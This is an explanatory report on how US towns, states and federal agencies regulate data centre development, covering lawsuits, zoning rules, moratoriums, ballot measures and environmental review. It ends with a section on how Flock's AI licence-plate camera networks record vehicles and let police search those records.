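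Plaintiffs must first show standing, meaning that the decision harms them in a way the law recognises. McCracken (2026) reported in *'Project Spring' is one step closer for Sand Springs after judge's dismissal* that a judge dismissed a suit over the Sand Springs rezoning for lack of standing in August, but gave the residents 20 days to amend it. Drummond's request matters partly because he argues that the state can sue even if the neighbours cannot. People who live very close usually have the best chance of showing standing. In Sangamon County, Illinois, the residents who sued in July 2026 to overturn a county approval live within about a mile of the site, according to Raju (2026) in *Residents sue Sangamon County, CyrusOne*.

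When opponents win on procedure, the decision usually goes back to the same officials, who can hold a proper hearing and approve the project again. The delay can still end the project if investors lose patience or an election changes the council.

Nobody seems to have counted how often these lawsuits succeed. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs, counted 20 proposals worth $98 billion that opponents or state officials blocked or delayed between April and June 2025, two-thirds of those it was tracking, but that figure combines cancellations with delays and lawsuits with political pressure. Developers also sue towns that turn them down.

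### Is the public hearing enough?

Developers and many local officials reply that zoning hearings are the ordinary democratic process. Elected officials vote in public, and voters can remove them. Feary told the Tulsa Flyer that major projects eventually go through agendas, meetings and votes, even when officials have signed NDAs. Developers also consider sites they never use. Announcing each one would invite speculators to buy nearby land and would worry neighbours about buildings that may never be built.

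Hearings can stop a project. In Matthews, North Carolina, developers withdrew a plan that would have funded half the city's budget after the mayor warned them that the vote against it would be unanimous. In Coweta, the planning commission voted against the data centre in January 2026, three months after the public learned of it. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, dropped the project in March.

The reply is much weaker where the council has already annexed the land or agreed to supply the power. Kyle Schmidt, who leads the Sand Springs residents' group, said that by the time citizens find out, "the decision's already been made and the rest is a mere formality". The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals* calls for local laws against all such agreements. Schmidt wants a narrower rule that would never let officials hide that someone is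 considering a data centre. If that rule applied from the first public decision, including an annexation, developers could still keep their prices and designs confidential, and neighbours would hear of the project in time to argue against it, though some land would cost more. Beale, which signed many of the Oklahoma agreements, has conceded that they "can inhibit the kind of communication we want to have with communities".

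## What can a town do with zoning rules, pauses and public votes?

A council that wants more control than a late hearing gives it can rewrite its zoning rules, temporarily stop taking applications, or let residents vote. All three work best before a developer applies. In many states, a developer who has a permit and has spent money relying on it has a "vested right" to build under the old rules.

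### Writing data centres into the zoning code

Many places have no rules for data centres, so planning staff treat them as warehouses, offices or light industry, which often makes them a by-right use, allowed without a hearing or vote. The usual remedy is to define data centres as a separate use, choose which districts allow them, and require a special-use permit for each project. A council or zoning board grants the permit after a hearing, often with conditions. In many states it must grant the permit if the developer proves that the project meets the written standards, so residents who wait for the hearing may be too late to change much.

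Linn County, Iowa, kept more control by creating a zoning district only for data centres, called EU-3. A staff report proposed the district in January 2026 (Linn County, 2026), and the county's supervisors adopted it in February. The developer of a large project must ask the supervisors to rezone its site to EU-3, and they can refuse. Inside Climate News' *Facing Its Third Data Center, an Iowa County Rolls Out Extensive Zoning* suggested that the ordinance may be one of the most comprehensive in the country. The table draws on Corridor Business Journal's *Linn County data center ordinance gets final approval* and Nieland's *Linn County leaders finalize data center ordinance* (2026). The size threshold comes from the version the planning commission recommended, as described in Corridor Business Journal's *Linn County data center zoning ordinance heading to Linn County supervisors*.

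| Subject | Linn County's requirement |
|---|---|
| What counts as large | More than 20 MW of design capacity, or more than 50 gallons of cooling water a minute |
| Distance | 200 feet from neighbouring property lines; 1,000 feet from residential zones and places of public assembly |
| Public meeting | The developer meets neighbours before applying |
| Water | An independent supply study with the application; a water-use agreement with the county before any building permit |
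| Power | Written proof from the supplier that it has the capacity |
| Money | An agreement that includes a fund for community improvements |

The water threshold of 50 gallons a minute is strict. It equals 72,000 gallons a day, about what 240 homes use. A data centre using 1.8 litres of water per kWh would reach it with only about 6 MW of computers.

Towns also need to set noise and generator limits in numbers. Text published by Rush County (2026), in Indiana, limits noise at the property line to 60 dB(A) by day and 45 dB(A) at night. It allows generator tests only on weekdays between 9 am and 5 pm, and requires 48 hours' notice to adjacent owners. A low hum can pass even a strict dB(A) limit, so a town worried about hum needs a separate limit for low frequencies.

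Distance reduces noise. Sound from a single machine in the open drops by about 14 decibels between 200 and 1,000 feet, though noise from a long row of fans fades more slowly. Distance gives much less protection from gas turbine exhaust, which spread for kilometres in Southaven. A council worried about turbines should restrict continuous on-site generation rather than rely on wider setbacks.

Strict standards can also fail because opponents find them too weak. In June 2026 commissioners in DeKalb County, Georgia, unanimously rejected draft rules that would have capped data centre campuses at 1 million square feet and kept them 750 feet from homes. Activists had argued that the draft did not protect water or health. The news organisation Capital B reported that some residents saw the vote as a victory, while others thought it left the county exposed. DeKalb had a pause in force at the time,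 but it was temporary.

### How a pause works

A moratorium stops a local government from accepting or approving applications while staff write new rules. Its legal basis varies by state, as Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* explains. Statutes in New Hampshire, Oregon and Minnesota expressly allow moratoriums, for up to a year in Minnesota. Elsewhere, councils rely on their general power to protect health and welfare. A New York attorney general's opinion and a Louisiana court have supported that approach if the restriction is reasonable.

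Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2001 that the power to zone does not necessarily include the power to suspend zoning. Towns in Pennsylvania, where developers want to build many large data centres, therefore lack the most common way to slow a project, which is to pause development.

The US Constitution also requires governments to pay for private property they take. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the US Supreme Court decided that courts must judge case by case whether a temporary ban on building amounts to a taking. A council can lower the risk of a taking by keeping the pause short, exempting existing applications and allowing exceptions for hardship. It usually also has to explain why it needs the time, set an end date and name a public purpose.

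The number of pauses grew quickly in 2026. *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) reports that the Digital Infrastructure Governance & Society (DIGS) lab, affiliated with the University of Virginia, had reviewed more than 300 local moratoriums in force across 45 states by early November. The lab reviewed 73 passed in June, 66 in July and 57 in August, which together exceed the total for the first five months of the year. It found only 28 for September, though that number could rise as more records come in.

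One year is the most common length for a pause, but lengths vary widely. Ypsilanti, Michigan, adopted a 60-day pause, while Harvey County, Kansas, adopted one of almost three years. Spotlight PA (2026) reported a two-year pause in Prince George's County, Maryland, where a proposal to build on the site of a closed shopping centre had led the county to set up a task force. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the Memphis council tied 6–6 on an 18-month pause and on 20 October passed a 135-day pause by 7 votes to 5.

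Local governments have extended at least 25 of the pauses. Several in California began with 45-day emergency ordinances, then extended them by months or years. DeKalb County began a 100-day pause in June 2025 and has renewed it repeatedly, most recently until 30 September 2026, as FOX 5 Atlanta's *Data center moratorium* (2026) reported. Repeated extensions weaken the legal case for a pause, because the council has to show that it is using the time to write rules.

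Some councils act before anyone has applied. Boise, Idaho, approved a moratorium on "mega data centers" on 10 November 2026, when no one had applied to build one there. Oshkosh, Wisconsin, and Edmond, Oklahoma, also acted without a pending project. Acting this early is probably safest, because no developer has yet spent money relying on a local permit.

### Why Forsyth County refused to pause

In July 2026, commissioners in Forsyth County, North Carolina, turned down a request to rezone land near Rural Hall for a data centre. But staff advised that data centres were already allowed by right in many of the county's other non-residential districts, according to *After rejecting one data center, Forsyth County confronts a harder question* (Montgomery, 2026). North Carolina also restricts "down-zoning", or reducing what owners may do with their land, without the owners' consent.

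Dan Besse proposed a 180-day pause on data centres in Forsyth County to review the rules. The proposal failed after the county attorney raised concerns about possible legal challenges (Laissle (2026), in *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*). Besse said it did not have enough support even for a public hearing (Montgomery (2026), in *Forsyth rejects data-center moratorium; Besse’s draft details proposed safeguards*).

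The attorney had reason to be cautious. A council justifies a pause by saying it needs time to write stricter rules, and that justification is weaker if state law stops it from applying those rules to land where data centres are already allowed by right. But other North Carolina governments judged the risk differently. Dozens adopted pauses in the first half of 2026, including Charlotte, whose council voted unanimously in June for a 150-day pause (Thomae, 2026, *Data center moratorium fever for NC local governments*).

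The developer ECO TIP West is suing to overturn Chatham County's moratorium. It says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750 MW data centre after the county confirmed in a zoning permit that the project was by-right. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* describes this case and two others. In Imperial County, California, a developer argues that an emergency ordinance requires a "current and immediate threat" to the public, and that local opposition does not qualify.

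After Hill County, Texas, adopted a moratorium, a developer demanded $100 million in damages because Texas counties generally have no zoning powers. The commissioners replaced the moratorium with a checklist for developers two weeks after adopting it, and the developer dropped the case in return for $100,000 in legal fees. County Judge Shane Brassell, the county's chief elected official, told The Texas Tribune that he still considered the moratorium a success and thought the checklist was more legally sound.

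WilmerHale, a law firm with clients in the AI and infrastructure industries, thinks the early results may mean that hasty pauses are vulnerable. That is reasonable advice for a Texas county, but the results are much weaker evidence about a Minnesota city acting under a statute that expressly allows a pause.

### When the project goes next door

Linn County already had a strict data centre ordinance when its supervisors voted 2–1 on 1 July 2026 to stop taking applications under it for 18 months, as Corridor Business Journal's *Linn County data center moratorium approved* (2026) reported. Brandy Meisheid, who proposed the pause, had supported Google's original plan near Palo but changed her mind as the list of possible projects grew to include up to 12 buildings in Cedar Rapids and six centres near Palo. An engineering firm had estimated that a proper regional water study would take about 17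 months.

Sami Scheetz voted against the pause, pointing out that the county had spent eight months and hired three consultants to write an ordinance it had never used, because no developer had applied. The county's zoning covers only land outside the cities, so a pause there would not stop a city from approving a data centre. A pause could also send projects "towards jurisdictions with fewer protections". A small town usually has less bargaining power than a county, because it has fewer planners and lawyers and one large taxpayer can transform its budget.

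Google turned to Palo about two weeks after the county adopted its ordinance and some four months before the pause. The case supports Scheetz's general point that developers can avoid strict rules by moving a short distance, but it was apparently the ordinance, which he had voted for, rather than the pause that drove Google away. Charlie Nichols, the county's planning director, had warned in February that developers might choose places with less demanding rules.

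The small town of Palo passed its own data-centre ordinance in July, while the county discussed an exception for Google (Billingham, 2026, *Linn County considers exception for Google*). By the end of October, Google had held an open house for residents and agreed to pay for a regional water study led by the county (Billingham, 2026, *Google gives Palo details and water study on data center*). However, the county's rules would have required Google to submit a water study anyway.

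The town of Salix, in western Iowa, annexed farmland for a possible data centre, and Woodbury County then adopted a one-year pause on data centres (Brummer (2026), in *Woodbury County approves 1-year moratorium on data centers*). Residents asked the town for a pause too, but the council refused in August, while Google was considering a project nearby (Brummer (2026), in *Northwest Iowa town votes against a data center moratorium*). The county's pause does not apply to the land Salix annexed, although that site prompted it.

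Supporters of the Linn County pause reply that good rules for one building do not determine how many buildings a region can supply with water and power. Jon Lee, who lives near a proposed gas plant, told the supervisors that only a pause could reveal "how many we can survive". This is a strong argument for a regional study, but the findings will matter only if the cities take part. Counties and their cities could solve much of the problem by adopting the same minimum standards, and Meisheid says she intends to organise a regional effort.

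### Putting it to the voters

In many places, residents can force a public vote by collecting signatures. They can use an initiative to propose a new rule, or a referendum to let voters uphold or cancel a council decision. Councils can also put questions on the ballot themselves, and some questions are only advisory.

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. The table follows the categories in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), from the election website Ballotpedia.

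| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full bans | 5 | Passed |
| Partial bans | 12 | Passed |
| Six-month moratoriums | 3 | Passed |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Passed |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Passed |
| Advisory votes against data centres | 2 | Passed |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Passed |
| Review of certain developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Failed |
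| Advisory votes in favour | 7 | Failed |
| Rezonings for data centres | 4 | Failed |
| Other measures allowing or supporting data centres | 2 | Failed |

Six votes earlier in the year also went against data centres. Including these, voters had passed 33 of 34 restrictive measures and defeated all 13 favourable ones by mid-November. This matches the total of 46 out of 47 votes against data centres in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026).

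These votes are not a representative sample of American opinion. A September count of 38 measures in *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, found that 31 had reached the ballot through citizens' petitions, which tend to come from towns where people are already angry. Even so, measures favourable to data centres won an average of only 20.2 per cent of the vote, which leaves little doubt that opinion in those towns was strongly against data centres.

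Many of the partial bans apply only above 25 MW. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists examples in the Ohio cities of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury. This limit stops hyperscale projects but allows traditional data centres. A developer might try to get round it by building several smaller centres. Voters in Mandan, North Dakota, will decide on 15 December on a measure that would prevent this by counting the combined demand of all the centres.

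A new measure in Janesville, Wisconsin, requires voters' approval for any project costing more than $450 million on the city-owned site of a former General Motors plant. Viridian Partners proposed an $8 billion, 800 MW campus of 11 buildings there. If voters reject a plan, the developer must win another referendum for the next one, according to Ballotpedia News (2026). This comes closer to consent than a ban does, because residents can judge an actual offer. But the rule covers only one site, and a developer may not want to spend years on a plan that voters could reject at the last step.

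Perry, Ohio, left the decision with officials but now requires developers of hyperscale centres that seek certain tax incentives to give the community financial guarantees. This addresses the risk that a town gives up tax revenue and the developer then fails to deliver, as happened in part with Foxconn. The requirement doesn't cover noise or water, and it doesn't apply to developers that seek no such incentives.

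Some votes concern only part of a project. In Clarksville, Arkansas, the council approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre, and residents forced a 1 December vote on whether to uphold the two ordinances. McCauley notes that this is not a direct vote on whether the centre goes ahead.

Opponents can also fail before a vote. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* gives several examples from early 2026. The town clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that voters could not hold a referendum on a tax incentive. Residents of Mason, Michigan, petitioned against data-centre rules that they thought were too weak, and the council repealed the rules, including the protections they contained. The mayor said the council could pass the same rules again at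 its next meeting.

### Voting out the officials

Residents who cannot reverse a decision can try to remove the people who made it. One way is a recall, a special vote to remove an official before the term ends. Montminy lists several recalls that data-centre disputes have led to. Residents can also vote officials out at an election, as they did in Festus, Missouri, in April 2026, when several council members lost their seats after they supported a data centre despite residents' objections, according to *Harvard scholar* (Mural, 2026), an article by a Harvard researcher on data centres and energy.

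Removing officials is slow, and a new council may be unable to withdraw an approval once the developer has vested rights. Removal probably works better as a warning to officials elsewhere. Data centres' effect on larger races is harder to judge. Sherrod Brown made them a central issue and won a Senate seat in Ohio in November, but Democrats gained hundreds of state legislative seats on the same day, so Brown might have won anyway.

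### How many projects have local rules stopped?

The best counts cover rules and votes, but they don't show what happened to each proposed data centre. Bridges (2026), who leads the database project, reports in *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States* that the DIGS lab had reviewed more than 700 federal, state and local policies by June. Ballotpedia tracks ballot measures.

Data Center Watch counts projects, but its figure for spring 2025 combines cancellations with delays and predates nearly all the moratoriums. The consultancy behind it, 10a Labs, may benefit if clients see local opposition as a serious risk. The count also can't separate projects that opponents stopped from those that would have failed anyway. This is a large gap because many of the largest projects come from newcomers that may never secure funding or electricity.

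Some projects move elsewhere when they meet local resistance. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns for moratoriums, cites one that was opposed in Memphis and then moved across the state line, where it still affects the same air and water. The institute uses the case to argue for a national pause.

Most pauses on data centre development seem to end in new rules. *Georgia Moratoria*, a public dataset by mjbommar (2026), records one that was followed by rules allowing data centres in heavy industrial zones, with closer review and closed-loop cooling. A few pauses lead to stricter limits. Groton, Connecticut, followed a one-year pause with a ban on centres larger than 12,500 square feet, according to AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*.

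Moratoriums have probably had little effect on the national total so far. The United States has almost 39,000 counties, cities and townships, so 300 moratoriums cover less than 1 per cent of them, although some are in large counties where developers most want to build. Brookings argues that pauses may quiet residents for a while but will not slow projects already under way. It thinks pauses work only if officials use the time to collect data and make the process more open.

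Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, sees a different burden for the industry, which now has to deal with the varying rules of hundreds of local governments. Many of the pauses expire between December 2026 and the summer of 2027. WilmerHale advises developers that the requirements that councils adopt during the pauses may matter more than the pauses themselves, because those requirements will apply to every later project.

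## Who studies the impact, and who can overrule a town?

Few councils have the staff to work out how a data centre would affect their water, air and roads, even if they pause applications for a year. A state or federal agency can do this through an environmental impact review, a study of a project's likely effects that officials must complete or consider before they decide. Higher levels of government can also overrule a town by stopping a project it wants or allowing one it has refused.

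### How a review works

The main American law on environmental review, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970, applies only to federal agencies. An agency must review a project when it has a decision to make about it, such as whether to issue a permit, lend money or lease federal land. Projects of a type that the agency has already found harmless need no further study. If the effects are uncertain, the agency writes a short assessment, which usually ends with a finding of no significant impact. Only a project with significant effects needs a full environmental impact statement.

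For a full statement, the agency asks the public what it should study and then publishes a draft that compares the project with alternatives, including not building it. Anyone can comment on the draft, and the agency must respond in its final version before it announces a decision.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) does not require a federal agency to choose the least harmful option. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". An agency can report that a project will badly harm a river and still approve it, unless another law forbids the harm.

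Courts enforce the duty to study a project's effects. If an agency ignored an important effect, a judge can cancel the permit, order more study and sometimes halt construction in the meantime. The judge cannot order the agency to refuse the project, and the agency can approve it again after a better review. In *Seven County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on how much to study and said agencies need not examine the effects of separate projects. That may let an agency review a gas pipeline without studying the data centre it would supply.

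Reviews can still stop projects because they take time. TechInformed cites a White House report that found a full environmental impact statement took 4.5 years on average, and a quarter took more than six. Those figures predate a 2023 law that set a two-year limit.

More than a dozen states have their own environmental review laws, though Texas and Mississippi do not. New York's law covers town councils and zoning boards as well as state agencies, and requires them to avoid or reduce harm as far as practicable. But it generally applies only when officials have discretion over a project, so a data centre that zoning allows by right usually needs no review.

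### Why federal review rarely applies

A typical data centre is built on private land with private money. The city or county decides on the zoning, and a state agency usually issues the air permit. Congress exempted the Environmental Protection Agency's Clean Air Act decisions from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), so even a federal air permit would not normally trigger an environmental review under NEPA.

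A data centre is most likely to trigger a federal review when it needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to fill a wetland. Developers can often avoid this by moving a building, and a small wetland loss may qualify for a general permit that needs no separate review. A gigawatt campus can therefore be built without any federal agency studying its effects, which leaves that study to the states.

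### New York's pause

New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on 4 June 2026, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill would stop the state for a year from issuing certain permits for large data centres.

Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, did not sign the bill. Her office said it was complex and needed more work, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). On 14 July she signed Executive Order 62 instead. Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) reported that her staff said an order was the fastest way to act while talks with the legislature continued.

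The order stops the state's Department of Environmental Conservation from deciding on discretionary permits (those it could refuse) for data centres that can use 50 MW or more. It does not affect local permits, so a town can still hold hearings and rezone land. But the developer then has to wait if the project also needs one of the paused state permits.

A second agency, the Department of Public Service, must write a generic environmental impact statement, which studies a whole class of projects at once. The statement must cover energy, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities, and the public must get a hearing and a comment period. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline. Hochul has said the process will take about a year, but the pause lasts until the study is finished.

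The table compares the order with the legislature's bill. Most of its information comes from DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

| | Executive Order 62 | Legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size covered | 50 MW or more | "Data centre" from 1 MW; "large data centre" from 20 MW |
| Length of pause | Until the state-wide study is finished | One year |
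| Projects that escape | Those whose state applications were complete before the order | Those under construction when the law takes effect |
| Public hearing | On the state-wide study | On individual projects, with notices on energy, water and tax incentives |
| Community benefits | Guidance to help towns negotiate | Payments required from certain large centres |

A generic study suits the problem because reviewing data centres one at a time can miss their combined effect. Those waiting to connect to New York's grid had requested nearly 12 GW by May 2026. But under the state's rules, a later project that stays within the conditions set in a generic study may need no further review. If those conditions are weak, developers could get approval more easily after the pause than before it.

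Hochul had not yet decided on the bill by 2 September, when Hughes (2026) noted in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* that she often leaves controversial bills until late in the year. Hodgson Russ lawyers thought she would probably veto it by the end of December, according to *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*. Assembly member Anna Kelles called Hochul's executive order "a step in the right direction" in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, but legislators have kept pressing Hochul to sign the bill.

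The pause has probably done New York little economic harm so far, since the biggest hyperscale projects had mostly gone elsewhere. The potential harm was clearer in Maine, where Governor Janet Mills, also a Democrat, vetoed a similar moratorium in 2026 because it would have blocked a proposed data centre in a town struggling after its mill closed.

### Texas's audit

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). Requests to connect had passed 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record peak demand, and about 90 per cent came from data centres, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). According to the announcement, no data-centre project could move forward until the audit was complete.

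In practice, ERCOT (2026) paused only new connection approvals for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. Smaller ones could still connect, and construction could continue. Gibson Dunn advised clients in *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) that the directive was "not a moratorium on data center development". Seventeen large projects, with an eventual demand of 6.6 GW, had completed every step except ERCOT's final approval.

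ERCOT is running two checks. In one, it tests whether large projects are real by asking about control of the land, contracts with builders and financial security. A project loses its place in the current round of grid studies if it fails or ERCOT gets no answer. This should help utilities and grid operators avoid planning for data centres that never open.

The other check, the community impact review, covers projects of 25 MW or more. ERCOT asks developers about tax breaks, water, noise, distance from neighbours and ownership. State regulators told a Texas House committee on 19 August that they had no explicit authority over these subjects and would rely on voluntary statements from developers (Warner and Thornton, 2026, *Data Center Industry Responds in Wake of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes*). ERCOT plans to name developers who don't answer, but only in a confidential version of its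 report. Its timetable doesn't include a draft for public comment, so the process is closer to a questionnaire than an environmental review.

Even a questionnaire could be useful in a state where counties generally have no zoning powers. The utility commission's chairman said the results would shape legislation in the session that starts in January 2027. A senior member of the House committee plans to propose ending the sales-tax exemption for data centres.

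ERCOT told grid companies in early September which projects had provisionally qualified and published its community questions on 18 September (Weber, 2026, *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*). Both reports are due on 10 December, a week before the commission meets to consider them.

### When a state removes local control

Pre-emption means that a higher level of government takes away a lower one's power to decide. West Virginia did this in 2025 with House Bill 2014, which exempts data centres that the state certifies as "high impact" from county and city rules on zoning, noise, lighting and land use. A county there cannot apply an ordinance like Linn County's to one of these projects.

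The law also gives the host county 30 per cent of the property tax. Half goes towards cutting the state's income tax, and most of the rest goes to other counties and a grid fund. People who live beside a data centre there have less control over it and receive less of the revenue than they would in Virginia. Supporters wanted to attract investment to a state that has lost much of its coal industry, and developers value a single decision from the state. The tax split is partly justified, because power and roads for a large campus can depend on people far beyond one county.

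### Washington speeds up permits

President Trump's Executive Order 14318 of July 2025 covers data centres that need more than 100 MW of new power for AI, along with the power lines and plants that serve them. It directs agencies to exempt more types of work from environmental review, move large projects through a federal fast-track programme and offer federal land. It also presumes that a federal loan or grant covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger review under the National Environmental Policy Act.

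The order cannot rezone private land, and it does little to speed up projects that need no federal permit. It matters more on federal sites, where local zoning has much less force. In the same month, the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

BAAJA, the permitting law that Trump signed in December 2026, goes further because it changes the statutes themselves. It revises NEPA, the Endangered Species Act and the laws on interstate power lines, and it sets rules on what data centres pay for the grid. Agencies have two years to write the new rules and deadlines, according to Heatmap's *BAAJA Is Now Law. Here’s What Happens Next* (2026). The first standards for a government-wide digital permitting system are due by early February. The law provides almost no money for this, so agencies will have to absorb the extra work.

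BAAJA also makes it harder for the federal government to withdraw a final permit (ABC News, *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers*, 2026). That could protect a wind farm from a president who opposes wind power, or a pipeline from a later president who opposes pipelines. Lavelle (2026) reports in *Data center impact hotly contested in federal permitting fight* that opponents fear the bill will lock in the Trump administration's decisions on federal land.

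An earlier House bill, the SPEED Act, would have cut the time to challenge a review in court to 150 days and limited who could sue and what judges could order. BAAJA does not necessarily include these terms.

Environmental lawyers at Earthjustice warned that BAAJA would "fast-track the dirty data center buildout". Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat who backed it, said it would "end data center free-loading". Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) argued that the law will give data centres some help, contrary to what some supporters claim, but is not a pure gift to the industry.

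A data centre on private land gains little directly from faster federal reviews, but it does benefit if the pipeline or power line that serves it is built sooner. A new power line also benefits other customers, which is why several clean-energy groups supported the law. The law could lower household bills and also bring more data centres, so the disagreement is partly about whether more data centres are a drawback.

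### Ireland and Chile

In Ireland, data centres used 5 per cent of metered electricity in 2015 and 22 per cent in 2024. Around 2021 the national grid operator in effect stopped offering them new connections near Dublin, but their use kept rising because centres that were already connected used more of their existing capacity. In December 2025 the energy regulator replaced the freeze with conditions. A large new data centre must provide generation or storage to match its full demand, on site or nearby, and must in time meet 80 per cent of its annual use from new Irish renewable power. Texas, by contrast, asks developers about these things but does not make them a condition of connecting.

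Irish councils have less freedom to refuse. South Dublin's council voted in 2022 to include a ban on new data centres in its development plan, but a government minister ordered it to remove the ban.

In Chile, a court sent an approved data centre back for further study. Google won environmental approval in 2020 for the project in Cerrillos, part of Santiago. It could have drawn 169 litres of groundwater a second, or 14.6 million litres a day, about as much as 13,000 American homes use. In February 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the approval because officials had not properly considered how climate change would affect the aquifer, but it did not ban the project. The ruling led Google to give up the approved design, and later that year the company said it would start a new application using air cooling.

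### Should the decision move up?

One argument for deciding at a higher level is that some costs cross town boundaries, such as higher capacity prices and drifting turbine exhaust, and no town council answers to the people who bear them. Towns also compete for projects, as Palo and Linn County did over Google, and a state-wide rule would stop developers from moving to the place with the weakest rules. Small towns are also at a disadvantage against large companies. *NY Just Passed a Moratorium on Data Centers*, a petition for New York's bill, argues that volunteer planning boards are "being steamrolled".

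Technology companies make the same argument for a different purpose. They say that blocking data centres helps China gain on the United States in AI, a harm that no zoning board has reason to consider. Heatmap's polling found that 71 per cent of Americans would oppose a data centre near their home, up from 42 per cent a year earlier. If every town could refuse, the country might build far fewer data centres than its people would accept on balance, since many who object to one nearby use the services it runs.

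Opponents of moving the decision reply that distant officials do not live with the noise. State control does not guarantee protection, since Mississippi's regulators let xAI run dozens of turbines without air permits. It also does not remove the imbalance in resources. Within three weeks of Abbott's directive, the law firm Holland & Knight had set up a Texas Data Center Association to lobby state policymakers. The argument about China supports building data centres somewhere, but not on a particular ranch.

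Minimum state standards for water, noise and disclosure would address much of the concern about weak towns while leaving councils free to refuse projects. West Virginia's law instead limits how strict a county can be. Neither approach addresses power prices, which depend on regional markets that no state in PJM controls alone.

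## What do AI camera networks record, and who can search the records?

Police hundreds of miles away may be able to search the records from a town's cameras. In Pflugerville, Texas, such searches went on for months while the city believed it had blocked them.

### One car and one camera

When a vehicle passes a Flock plate reader, its movement triggers the camera, which captures six to 12 frames, according to Jalopnik's *How Do Flock Cameras Work?*. The camera sends the images to a cloud server, where machine-learning software reads the plate and works out details such as the vehicle's make and colour.

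Each record contains pictures of the plate and the vehicle, the plate number and state, the date and time, and the camera's location, according to Flock Safety's *License Plate Reader Policy* (2025). It also contains a description of the vehicle. Lieberman's article for Flock, *Vehicle Recognition Software for Investigation-grade LPR* (2026), lists body type, bumper stickers, roof racks and toolboxes among the details officers can search for.

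The record does not include the driver's name or address, which Flock points out in response to privacy concerns. Police can still find the registered owner by looking up the plate in state vehicle records, but those records don't show who was driving.

The software then compares the plate and state with hot lists of wanted plates and alerts officers within moments of a match. Some lists come from national databases of stolen cars and missing people, and customers can add their own. A Flock Safety product sheet gives the example of an alert when a suspended student's car enters a campus. Under the Pflugerville Police Department's *Automated License Plate Reader Standard Operating Procedures*, an officer must check the plate by eye and confirm that the listing is still valid before acting, because hot lists can be out of date.

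Most passing cars match no list, but Flock keeps their records too. For years it deleted them after 30 days unless a customer chose another period. In August 2026 Garrett Langley, the company's chief executive, cut the default to seven days for new police customers, while existing customers kept the periods they had. Langley (2026) justified the change in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* by noting that when officers search without a full plate, they do so within a week more than 90 per cent of the time. That figure excludes full-plate searches, the kind that reveal where a particular car has been.

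### Searching by description and pattern

In this process, machine learning mainly reads the plate and describes the vehicle. Langley says Flock trains its models on plate designs from all 50 states and retrains them every week. The software gives each reading a confidence score and sends no alert for doubtful readings. Flock puts its plate-reading accuracy at just over 96 per cent, so a large network still produces many errors. Adding the time and place, checking a hot list and deleting old records are ordinary database work that needs no AI.

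Officers can search by vehicle description without a plate number, for example for a dark SUV with a roof rack near a burglary. *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a 2024 company presentation that promoted this as a way to build cases "with less information upfront".

Flock has since added plain-language search, called FreeForm. Flock Safety's *The Future of Investigations* (2025) gives the example "white F-150 with a ladder in the back". Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm* also describes searching video footage for people, with the example "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat". The results for people come from video cameras connected to the system, while plate readers supply results about vehicles.

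Flock says that FreeForm does not use facial recognition and that it moderates searches. But police can still single out a person by describing characteristics that they should not use lightly. Search records reviewed for 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* sometimes referred to a person's race or signs of their politics. Some searches covered many hundreds of cameras.

Other tools look for patterns across many records.

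| Tool | What the software finds |
|---|---|
| Convoy analysis | Vehicles that often travel with a given vehicle |
| Multi-location search | Vehicles that passed cameras in several chosen places |
| Plate-swap insights | One plate on more than one vehicle within 30 days |
| Multi-state insights | Suspect vehicles that cameras photographed in several states |
| Hot-list hotspots | Places with many hot-list matches |

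Government Technology explains convoy analysis with the example of thieves who arrive in one car and leave in two. An officer enters the stolen car's plate and looks for the car that regularly accompanies it. A detective could find the same link by comparing lists of plates, but that would take far longer.

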